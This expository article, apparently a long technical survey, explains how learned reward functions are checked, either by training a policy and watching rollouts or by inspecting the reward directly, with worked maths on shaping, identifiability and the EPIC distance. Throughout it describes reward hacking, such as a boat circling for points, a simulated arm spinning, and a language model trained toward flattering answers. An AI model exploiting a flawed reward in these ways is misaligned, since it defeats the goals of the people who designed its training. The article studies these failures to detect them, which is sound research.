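# Checking a Learned Reward Function by Training a Policy on It or by Examining It Directly

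## The two ways of checking a learned reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical score, called the reward. A reward function is the rule that assigns this score to what the agent does. A programmer can write the rule down for a board game, but nobody has managed to do so for cooking, driving or answering questions well, so engineers instead fit a function to people's comparisons, demonstrations or ratings. This function, called a learned reward, can be wrong. Engineers can check it by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does, or by examining the function itself.

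### Rewards, policies and comparisons

A small example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the basic terms. A robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values every room equally, at 1 point per clean room. This is the true reward, the one the designer wants. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, here which rooms to clean. A rollout is one recorded run of the policy in its environment, such as cleaning the attic and the kitchen. The return of that rollout is the sum of its rewards, 1 + 1 = 2. (In longer tasks the sum usually discounts later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1.) Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The same terms apply to language models, where the policy is the rule by which the model produces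 answers, a rollout is an answer, and a neural network called a reward model scores it.

Suppose the owner cannot state the points but can say which of two recordings she likes better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that such answers can train a neural network to supply the reward. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks one, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its scores predict the picks. With 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, they got a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

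$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Here R(A) and R(B) are the returns of the two clips under the learned reward. If clip A shows three clean rooms and clip B shows one, the probability that the owner picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. Fitting minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to each actual pick, which is 0.13 if she picks A and 2.13 if she picks B.

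Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where only the difference between two players' ratings matters. Adding 10 to every clip's return leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point. The formula also assumes that raters choose almost at random when two clips have nearly equal returns and make almost no mistakes when the returns are far apart. Christiano and colleagues relaxed this assumption by supposing that raters answer at random one time in ten. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) still use the formula in part of *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, but acknowledge that the assumption can be limiting.

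### When the learned reward is wrong

If every pair of clips the owner saw differed only in the attic, a learned reward of 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms would predict her picks exactly as well as the true reward. It would still be misspecified, meaning that it differs from the true reward in a way that can change which behaviour is best. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that misspecification occurs whenever the reward used in training fails to preserve the true objective's ranking.

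A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic can raise its learned return from 0 to 1, while leaving the owner with one clean room instead of two. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable when they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. The definition is demanding, but it does not cover everything an owner would mind. A learned reward function that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable in this sense, because no switch raises the learned return while lowering the true one. A robot trained on it may still leave the kitchen dirty, because it gets no reward for cleaning it.

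Strictly speaking, reward hacking occurs when training makes the bad switch. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it as occurring when the policy optimised for the imperfect reward earns less true reward than some base policy. By that definition, the attic-only robot has hacked its reward if it replaced a robot that cleaned two rooms, but not if it replaced one that stood idle.

The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average without finishing the race. The game's programmers wrote that score by hand, but learned rewards go wrong in much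 the same way. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training on Pong, the resulting agent sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score any, which led to very long rallies.

### Training a policy on the reward

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call the usual way of checking a learned reward the "rollout method", which has four steps.

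1. Freeze the learned reward, so that its parameters no longer change. (Christiano and colleagues updated reward and policy side by side, so their policies chased a moving target.)
2. Train a policy on the frozen reward with a reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Run the policy in its environment and record the rollouts.
4. Judge the rollouts. In a constructed experiment the designer knows the true reward and can compute the true return. Elsewhere a person has to watch, or read.

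The last step is the least clearly defined. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found no formal account of how designers carry it out. Their anecdotal impression is that designers judge trained policies subjectively and then consider how the reward might have contributed to anything odd.

With language models, the second step usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, training maximises the reward model's score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted. A large β keeps the policy near the reference model's answers, so its rollouts provide little evidence of how the reward model scores anything else.

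### Examining the reward directly

Direct inspection means judging the reward function without training a policy on it. It takes four forms, and the faulty reward from above (1 for the attic, nothing for the rest) illustrates the faults each form can reveal.

The simplest direct check is to score chosen inputs. The examiner picks cases whose order is beyond dispute and checks whether the reward ranks them the same way. Two clean rooms should score higher than one, yet the faulty reward gives 0 for the bedroom and kitchen together and 1 for the attic. Knox and colleagues include this among eight sanity checks they devised for driving rewards. They check that the reward ranks one trajectory above another when people agree that it is better.

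An examiner can also measure which inputs the score depends on by changing one part of the input and checking whether the score changes. If the kitchen goes from dirty to clean, the faulty reward stays the same. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, measured this dependence for image inputs by computing gradients and by blurring patches of the image. They recommend using the resulting maps to form a hypothesis about what the network computes, and hand-made inputs to test it.

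A learned reward can be compared with a reference where one exists, either the true reward of a benchmark or a stand-in fitted to a much larger set of human data. Gleave and colleagues devised EPIC, a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead rank 500 trajectories by the learned reward and by the true one and compute how well the two rankings agree. References are rare outside benchmarks, since people learn a reward because they cannot write the true one down. When there is no reference, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different techniques or from different data, because a large cluster of similar results is more likely to be correct. That argument weakens if all the rewards were learned from the same flawed data.

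The remaining form of inspection is a search for inputs that the reward scores too high. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) fits a model of how the environment responds to actions, then synthesises imaginary runs that maximise the predicted reward and asks the user to label them. On the faulty reward, the search could return a run that tours only the attic and gets a top score while two other rooms are visibly dirty. A second term in the search objective, with weight λ, favours realistic runs. If λ is zero, the runs can be incomprehensible to the person judging them, and if it is very high, the search cannot reach the unusual cases that make it useful. This form of inspection is the closest to the rollout method because it also optimises against the reward, but it optimises single imagined runs that no agent has to act out.

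### What good and bad rollouts prove

A trained policy's behaviour depends on both the reward and the optimiser, the algorithm that trained it, and either can fail on its own.

| | Optimiser succeeds | Optimiser fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward right** | Good rollouts, and the check rightly accepts the reward | Bad rollouts, and the check rejects a sound reward: a false alarm |
| **Reward wrong** | Bad rollouts if the error matters in the test environment; good rollouts, and a false pass, if it does not | Usually bad rollouts, with two faults behind them; a false pass if the optimiser misses the behaviour that the reward overpays |

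Bad rollouts can appear in three of the four cells, so the designer cannot tell from them alone what to repair. The upper right cell can have causes other than too little training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites CoinRun, a game in which the coin always lay on the right and agents confused running to the right with getting the coin. The reward for the coin was correct throughout, so someone who moved the coin, saw the agent run past it and rewrote the reward would be fixing the wrong part.

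*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) separates the two faults by comparing the learned reward's scores for the trained policy and for a policy known to be good. One of its tasks was Reacher, in which a simulated arm must touch a target. The learned reward predicted 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, yet the arm trained on it spun very fast instead of reaching. The trained policy's learned return was 45.0, against 3.4 for the good policy, but its true return was −42.7, against −5.6. The reward was at fault because it scored the spinning above the good policy. If the good policy had received the higher learned return, the optimiser would have been suspect. The diagnosis requires a good policy for comparison, which Tien and colleagues could train because they knew the true reward. It is also a form of direct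 inspection, since it consists of scoring chosen inputs.

Good rollouts do not show that the learned reward is correct either. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an agent that can reach three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the rollouts look perfect. If A is out of reach at deployment, the same reward sends the agent to C, the worst of the three. The lower right cell also contains a different kind of false pass. Skalse and colleagues describe training runs in which the true return rises with the learned return, then suddenly collapses while the learned return keeps rising. A policy taken from before the collapse gives good rollouts, but a stronger optimiser or a longer run gives bad ones from the same reward.

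Gleave and colleagues call rejecting a sound reward a false negative and accepting a wrong one a false positive. "Positive" here means that the reward passed, the reverse of medical usage, so "false alarm" and "false pass" are clearer terms. Direct inspection can produce both errors too, though never because an optimiser failed. It gives false alarms when it flags harmless differences, such as those made by potential shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state, and this changes the reward's values but not the optimal policies. Michaud and colleagues warn that their own methods flag some changes that would not stop a policy from succeeding. Inspection gives false passes when the faults lie outside the inputs the examiner tried. Gleave and colleagues attribute this limit to every black-box check, including rollouts.

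### What each check spends, and when it can start

The rollout method requires environment steps and computing time to train a policy, then human attention to examine its behaviour. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of training on an Atari game cost about 25 dollars in computing, compared with about 36 dollars, at the US minimum wage, for the five hours of labelling behind the reward. But the training cost recurs each time the reward is revised. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to humanoid robots and costly physics simulators as settings where rollouts are expensive or risky. Risk is a particular problem for this check because it reveals a bad reward only after a policy trained on that reward misbehaves.

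Scoring an input takes one pass through the network, and even the slower comparisons can finish in hours or less. The greater burden of inspection is human effort. Michaud and colleagues note that hand-made inputs take time to construct. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to verify by hand whether a reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. Inspection can also require data from the environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took their 500 test trajectories from a policy at different stages of training on the true reward, and Reddy and colleagues needed recordings of random behaviour to build their model of the environment.

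Inspection can start as soon as a first version of the reward exists, whereas the rollout method has to wait for a trained policy. Michaud and colleagues want to catch a bad reward before training a policy, and certainly before deploying one. They expect the case for inspecting rewards to grow. An objective can be simpler than the policy that achieves it, as "get to the airport" is simpler than the list of turns that leads there, and as agents become more capable, their policies may become harder to read while their objectives stay much the same. This is a conjecture, and they concede that human objectives are too complicated to describe by hand. The two checks also overlap in practice, since one of the eight sanity checks of Knox and colleagues is to take undesirable behaviour seen in trained policies and examine whether the reward encourages it.

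The evidence on how the two checks compare comes from mathematical results, simulated tasks with a known true reward, and experiments on the reward models of language models. Faults in deployed systems also show what developers caught and how late they caught it.

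## Theory: what a policy and a reward each reveal about the other

A designer can watch rollouts and infer the reward that produced the policy's behaviour, or inspect the reward function and predict the behaviour that a wrong score will cause. Theorists have worked out how much each inference can establish, mostly for small, idealised environments with a finite number of states and actions.

### What the winning outcome leaves open

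The three-state example of Gleave and colleagues is easier to analyse with numbers.

| Outcome | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 |

While A is open, no number of rollouts can distinguish the two rewards. Once A closes, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C and earns a true reward of 0, instead of the 5 it would earn at B. Its regret, the true reward lost by following the policy that is best for the learned reward, is therefore 5. An examiner who knows that B should score higher than C can find the swap with three evaluations by scoring the outcomes directly.

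With more outcomes, the agent's choice leaves much more of its ranking unknown. Ten outcomes can be ranked in 10! = 3,628,800 strict orders. Seeing which one the agent picks rules out nine tenths of these, but 9! = 362,880 remain because the choice gives no information about how the agent ranks the other nine. For n outcomes, (n − 1)! of the n! orders remain. The ranking below the favourite matters when the favourite is unavailable.

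The designer can recover the lower-ranked outcomes by closing the door to the winning one and running the agent again to find the runner-up. After n − 1 runs only one outcome is left, so the whole order is known. If training never included a closed door, each run may need a newly trained policy. Reading the same order off the reward function takes ten evaluations and a sort. But this comparison overstates the advantage of inspection, because real environments do not come with a list of outcomes. Without one, an examiner has to know where to look for the high-scoring outcomes that an optimiser would search for by itself.

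A complete ranking of outcomes still leaves out the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which matter when actions have uncertain results. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for outcomes A, B and C give the same ranking as 10, 9 and 0. But they can lead to different choices when an agent can have either B for certain or a gamble with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C. The gamble is worth 6 under both sets of rewards, so the agent takes it when B is worth 5 and refuses it when B is worth 9.

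### Why potential shaping is harmless

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward does not change the optimal policy. This is called potential shaping, and Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Designers use potential shaping to speed up learning, for instance with a potential that rises as the agent nears its goal.

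Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum behind the result. Take a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, and let U be its original return. With shaping, the return becomes

$$U_\Phi = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[R(s_t)+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum of the shaping terms telescopes, leaving only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁), the second step, discounted once, subtracts it, and the other potentials between the two ends cancel in the same way. The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero in an endless run with γ below 1, and it is zero in a finite run if the last state has a potential of zero. Shaping then shifts the return of every run from the same start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

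In a small example, γ is 0.5 and an agent can reach the end of its task through state X or state Y. The potentials are 2 at the start, −6 at X, 20 at Y and 0 at the end.

| Route | Reward, step 1 | Reward, step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through X, original | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Through X, shaped | −5 | 16 | −5 + 0.5 × 16 = 3 |
| Through Y, original | 4 | 0 | 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 |
| Through Y, shaped | 12 | −20 | 12 − 0.5 × 20 = 2 |

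All four rewards have changed, one of them by 20 points. But each return has fallen by exactly 2, which is the potential of the start state, so the route through X is still better by 1.

The condition on the last state is easy to overlook. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states, meaning states where a run stops. Entering the good one gives a reward of 100 and entering the bad one gives none, but the good one has a potential of 10 and the bad one a potential of 1000. After shaping, the reward is 100 + 10γ for the good state and 1000γ for the bad one, so the agent prefers the bad state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops prevents this. The rule also applies when a time limit cuts a run off, because the state the agent is in at that point counts as terminal. An examiner therefore has to check how runs end before dismissing a difference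 between two rewards as mere shaping.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that without more knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive number may lead to a suboptimal policy. In one fixed environment, many other changes are harmless, just as swapping B and C was harmless while A stayed open.

### What different policies determine about the reward

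In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer a demonstrator's hidden reward from its behaviour. Their theorems apply equally to a designer who judges a learned reward by the rollouts of a policy trained on it, since she too relies only on behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as

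$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a$$

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the discounted reward the agent collects from each state onwards. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. Many rewards satisfy these inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy optimal.

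In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much the reward can vary when the optimal policy is known. Someone who knows everything an optimal policy would do in every state knows which actions are best there. The other actions can be worse by any positive amount, and each state can have any value. Rollouts reveal less than the full policy, because an optimal agent may never visit some states that it could reach. The reward in those states is practically unconstrained, except that it must not make a detour into them worthwhile.

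An agent that makes mistakes is more informative, as long as its mistakes depend on the reward. Suppose it picks each of the three outcomes with a probability proportional to e^(R/λ), where a larger λ means more randomness. With λ = 5, an agent using the true reward reaches A, B and C in about 67, 24 and 9 percent of runs, while one using the learned reward reaches them in about 67, 9 and 24 percent. A few hundred runs would show the swap without anyone closing A. With λ = 1, an agent using the true reward reaches B about 7 times in 1,000 runs and C about once in 22,000, so detecting the swap would take far more runs.

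Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analysed noisy agents of this kind in tasks with many steps. Their agent receives a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its choices random. They prove that the rewards consistent with its policy π are exactly those of the form

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where T gives the probabilities of the next state and v is any function of the state. The policy fixes the logarithm, and the rest is potential shaping with −v as the potential. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies 300 independent ones, since its four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state.

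In a single environment this freedom is harmless, because shaping does not alter what the agent does, but it can cause problems when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 4 for each state, and another gives 8 for one and 0 for the other. The action's expected reward is 4 under both functions, so the agent behaves identically. If the environment changes so that the action reaches the 8-point state nine times in ten, its expected reward is still 4 under the first function but 7.2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a learned reward can match the true one in expectation in the old environment and still take any expected values at all in the new one. Perfect rollouts in a simulator therefore do not guarantee good behavior on the real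 machine. The theorem requires that the reward can vary with the state an action leads to, as it often does in robotics and games.

Observing an agent in more than one environment removes most of the ambiguity about its reward. Cao and colleagues show that two noisy policies determine a shared reward up to a constant if the agents have different discount rates or act in sufficiently different environments. With 100 states and 4 actions, the two policies give 400 equations for 200 unknown state values. If the environments are nearly alike, however, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

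Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environments. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It would do this whether the only reward was at x or there was also a smaller reward at a square y on the way. But when the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, so y must have a reward of its own.

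When the experimenter can set the transition probabilities, an algorithm can recover the agent's rewards using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. It first has the agent choose between pairs of states. One environment can include many pairs, so each round halves the candidates for the best state, and 1,024 states need ten rounds. A similar search finds the worst state. In every other state, the algorithm then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

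Amin and Singh concede that nobody controls a real environment so completely. They also simulated an agent on a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They could see the agent's entire policy, but when they inferred the reward from a single maze, their estimate was off by more than 5 on at least one square, even with the best of the many mazes and settings they tried.

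These theorems also assume that the agent is optimal, or noisy in a known way, and a trained agent may be neither. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, an agent moves on a small grid with pits, and the teacher raises the reward for falling into one. Above 7.774 points, a pit becomes the best destination. At 20 points the agent headed for the nearest pit in all ten training runs, as it should have under that reward. At 5 points it also went for a pit, but only because it had not learned well enough to pass up a shortcut. The behaviour looked the same in both cases, and *Q-Learning Lab* distinguishes them by computing the optimal policy for each reward, which is feasible on a small grid. It reports that the 5-point case was at first misread as reward hacking.

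### How much an error changes behaviour

Someone who examines the reward function directly can see differences that rollouts hide, but she still has to judge which of them matter, and the size of a difference is a poor measure of its harm. If a learned reward multiplies the true one by 100, A, B and C score 1,000, 500 and 0. The largest difference from the true reward is 990, but the agent still goes to A, or to B if A closes. If the learned reward instead swaps the two best outcomes, giving A 5 points and B 10, the largest difference is only 5, but the agent goes to B even when A is open, with a regret of 5. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars.

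Scale does matter once the training objective has a second term, as it does for language models that pay a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Multiplying the reward by 100 then has the same effect on the policy as dividing the penalty's weight β by 100. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) examines what this kind of training does with a partly wrong reward. It splits the learned reward r into two parts:

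$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$$

q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is a spurious feature that raters happened to reward, and α measures how closely the reward tracks what it should. In one of the paper's cases, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

For example, suppose that 60 percent of a model's answers are good (q = 1, s = 0), 39 percent are plainly bad (q = 0, s = 0) and 1 percent are bad but flattering (q = 0, s = 4). With α = 0.5, the learned reward gives them 0.5, 0 and 2 points respectively. It ranks a random good answer above a random bad one 97.5 percent of the time, because only one bad answer in forty is flattering.

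Training with a drift penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At β = 1, the share of good answers rises from 60 to 68 percent. At β = 0.25, it falls to 13 percent, and nearly all the rest are flattering. Multiplying the reward by four at β = 1 would have the same effect. A designer who judged this reward by rollouts at β = 1 would find an improvement and accept the reward without seeing most of the flattery it can produce.

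### When low error guarantees low regret

A reward that is nearly right everywhere cannot do much harm. Let R be the true reward and R̂ the learned one, and suppose they differ by at most ε on every outcome. Let a be the truly best outcome and b the one that the learned reward ranks highest. Then

$$R(a)-R(b)=[R(a)-\hat R(a)]+[\hat R(a)-\hat R(b)]+[\hat R(b)-R(b)]\le \varepsilon+0+\varepsilon$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive because b has the highest learned reward, so the regret is at most 2ε. In a task with many steps, an error of ε at each step adds up to at most ε/(1 − γ) over a run, so the bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε for γ = 0.99.

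Test sets measure an average error, however, which can be small even when the learned reward makes a large mistake on a rare input. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 recorded outcomes is C, and the learned reward gives C 11 points instead of 0 but is correct on the other 999. The average error is 11/1,000 = 0.011, which is small on a scale from 0 to 10. The optimised agent still goes to C every time, and its regret is 10.

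A low average error guarantees low regret only when the error is small compared with the share of the rarest outcome in the data. If the average error is δ and every outcome makes up at least a share p of the data, the errors on a and b each have a weight of at least p in the average. Their sum therefore cannot exceed δ/p, and neither can the regret. In the example, the bound is 0.011/0.001 = 11, barely above the actual regret of 10. An average error below 0.001 would have guaranteed a regret below 1. For any fixed average error above zero, one can construct data in which a disastrous outcome is rare enough to go unnoticed, and if the data omit an outcome altogether, there is no guarantee.

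When there are few outcomes, a designer can collect enough data to make the bound useful. This is not possible for language, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Some of these must have a share of 10⁻⁸⁰ or less, so no achievable test error is small enough. Confidence in a language reward model therefore has to rest on either the belief that the network generalises sensibly or a drift penalty strong enough to keep the policy near answers that the data cover. Gleave and colleagues prove a regret bound for their EPIC distance, which removes shaping and scale before comparing rewards, but that bound also depends on the coverage of the data.

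A trained policy reveals the mistake about C in its first rollout, because the optimiser has already searched for outcomes with high reward. Directly searching the reward function for its highest-scoring input would also find the mistake, but checking a fresh random sample of 100 outcomes would miss it about nine times in ten.

### Mistaking value for reward

Some errors in a learned reward are small in every state but still ruin the policy, because the agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study errors that come from confusing reward with value. The value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from there onwards. For someone who wants to reach the attic, being halfway up the stairs has value but no reward of its own. A learned reward function that gives reward for being halfway up is therefore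 treating a means as an end.

Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then arrives at the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and the agent can either stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. This is the best possible average. Suppose the learned reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20 = 5 instead of −1. An agent that keeps cycling then collects 105 learned points per 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 5 per step, so the optimal policy for the learned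 reward stays there forever. Its true average is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

A smaller error is enough. With these numbers, any score above 0.99 at the instrumental goal keeps the agent there, so the learned reward need only be wrong by about 2 points in one state, on a scale that spans 101. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, once M is large enough and ε small enough. They define the degree of confusion as the weight w in the mixture (1 − w) × reward + w × value, up to scale and a constant.

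Potential shaping also adds value to a reward, but in a form that does no harm. With the value function V as the potential, it adds γV(s′) − V(s), so an agent gains nothing by staying in a state with a high V. If the designer adds only V(s), the agent receives the bonus at every step it stays there. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues on a related learned reward, the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one. The exact optimal advantage preserves the optimal policies, but agents trained on approximations of it did poorly in a set of tasks.

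Fitting a reward function to people's comparisons can produce a value function instead. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a robot that should reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person should be indifferent between two clips that both stop short of the treasure, since neither earned any reward. Real people would choose the clip in which the robot gets closer. Marklund and colleagues model such a person as judging a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state. They prove that if the person compares single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the standard fitting method learns the value function plus a constant instead of the reward. With longer clips, it learns a blend of reward and value.

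More data would not help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step if raters follow the formula exactly and compare clips of different lengths, including a single step against an empty clip. The problem is therefore the assumed model of the rater. As a possible remedy, Van Roy describes fitting a reward function and a value function together, so that the value function can absorb the part of each choice that concerns the future. Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone will separate the two perfectly, and in their example a small amount of value left in the reward is enough to cause harm.

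In a similar case from a 2018 experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward for the video game Montezuma's Revenge climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The paper that cites this experiment also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. If the therapist's learned reward were positive for each short spell without handwashing, endless short spells would earn more reward than a cure, because a cured patient stops coming.

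The danger arises in environments where high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in states with high value but a reward well below average. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

This failure is easy to see in a rollout because the agent never leaves the ladder. Scoring single states is less reliable. Only the common state and the instrumental goal are ranked in the wrong order, and an examiner may well share the confusion that produced the error and agree that being closer to the key is better. Scoring whole runs works better. If the instrumental goal scores 1, spending 102 steps there earns 102 learned points, while a full cycle that reaches the terminal goal earns 101, and few people would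 accept that ranking.

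## Comparing reward functions without training a policy

A useful distance between two reward functions has to ignore scale and potential shaping, which change the reward values but not the best behaviour. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed, removes both before comparing the rewards. It doesn't require training a policy, but it needs a reference reward and a choice of situations in which to compare them.

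### How EPIC works

EPIC operates on transitions. A transition is a single step, in which an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′. The calculation first replaces each reward R by a canonical version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving s, with the action and the destination drawn at random, and m̄ is the average of m over randomly drawn states. Suppose someone has shaped R by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Then γm(s′) contains −γΦ(s′), which cancels the potential of the state the agent enters, and −m(s) contains Φ(s), which cancels the potential of the state it leaves. Both terms also add multiples of the average potential, which −γm̄ removes, along with any constant added to every reward.

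In a small example, a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen and earns 1 point for going from the hall to the kitchen. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the shaped reward uses a potential of 0 for the hall and 4 for the kitchen.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical version of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −4 | 0.125 |
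| Kitchen to kitchen | 0 | −2 | −0.125 |

Under the shaped reward, the average reward is 1.5 for moves from the hall, −3 for moves from the kitchen and −0.75 for all moves. The canonical value of going from the hall to the kitchen is therefore 3 + 0.5 × (−3) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.75) = 0.375. The original reward gives the same value, 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and turns it into a distance:

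$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward does not change the distance. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards (ρ = 1), about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards (ρ = 0), and 1 for a reward and its negative (ρ = −1). Without the canonical step, the original and shaped rewards in the table would have a correlation of 0.84 and a distance of 0.29, although the same policies are optimal for both.

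A correlation is an average over transitions, so the examiner has to choose which transitions to include and how often, a choice called the coverage distribution. Usually she runs a policy in the environment, perhaps one that acts at random, and samples from the transitions it produces. If a state never appears in the samples, its reward has no effect on the distance.

### What a small distance guarantees

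Let R_A be the true reward and R_B the learned one, let π_A and π_B be their optimal policies, and let G be the true return. Gleave and colleagues proved that

$$G(\pi_A)-G(\pi_B)\le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

The left side is the regret, and ‖R_A‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward. K must be large enough that, at every time step, the probability of either optimal policy making any given transition is at most K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. If a transition makes up one millionth of the coverage distribution and π_B is certain to make it at some time step, K must be at least a million. If the coverage distribution omits that transition, no K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply.

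The bound holds in every environment that meets the condition, including those the agent has never entered, while rollouts measure regret only in the environment where they are run. But the bound is very loose. With 100 states and 4 actions, uniform coverage of every combination allows K to reach 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000. For γ = 0.99 and a reward of size 1, the right side is then 64 million times the distance. If no single reward is larger than 1, the regret can't exceed 200, so the bound adds information only for distances below about 3 in a million. Leaving out impossible transitions raises this threshold. If every action has one certain result, only 400 transitions are possible, so K falls to 400 and the threshold rises to about 3 in 10,000, which is still far below the distance of 0.026 for the best learned reward in the experiments below.

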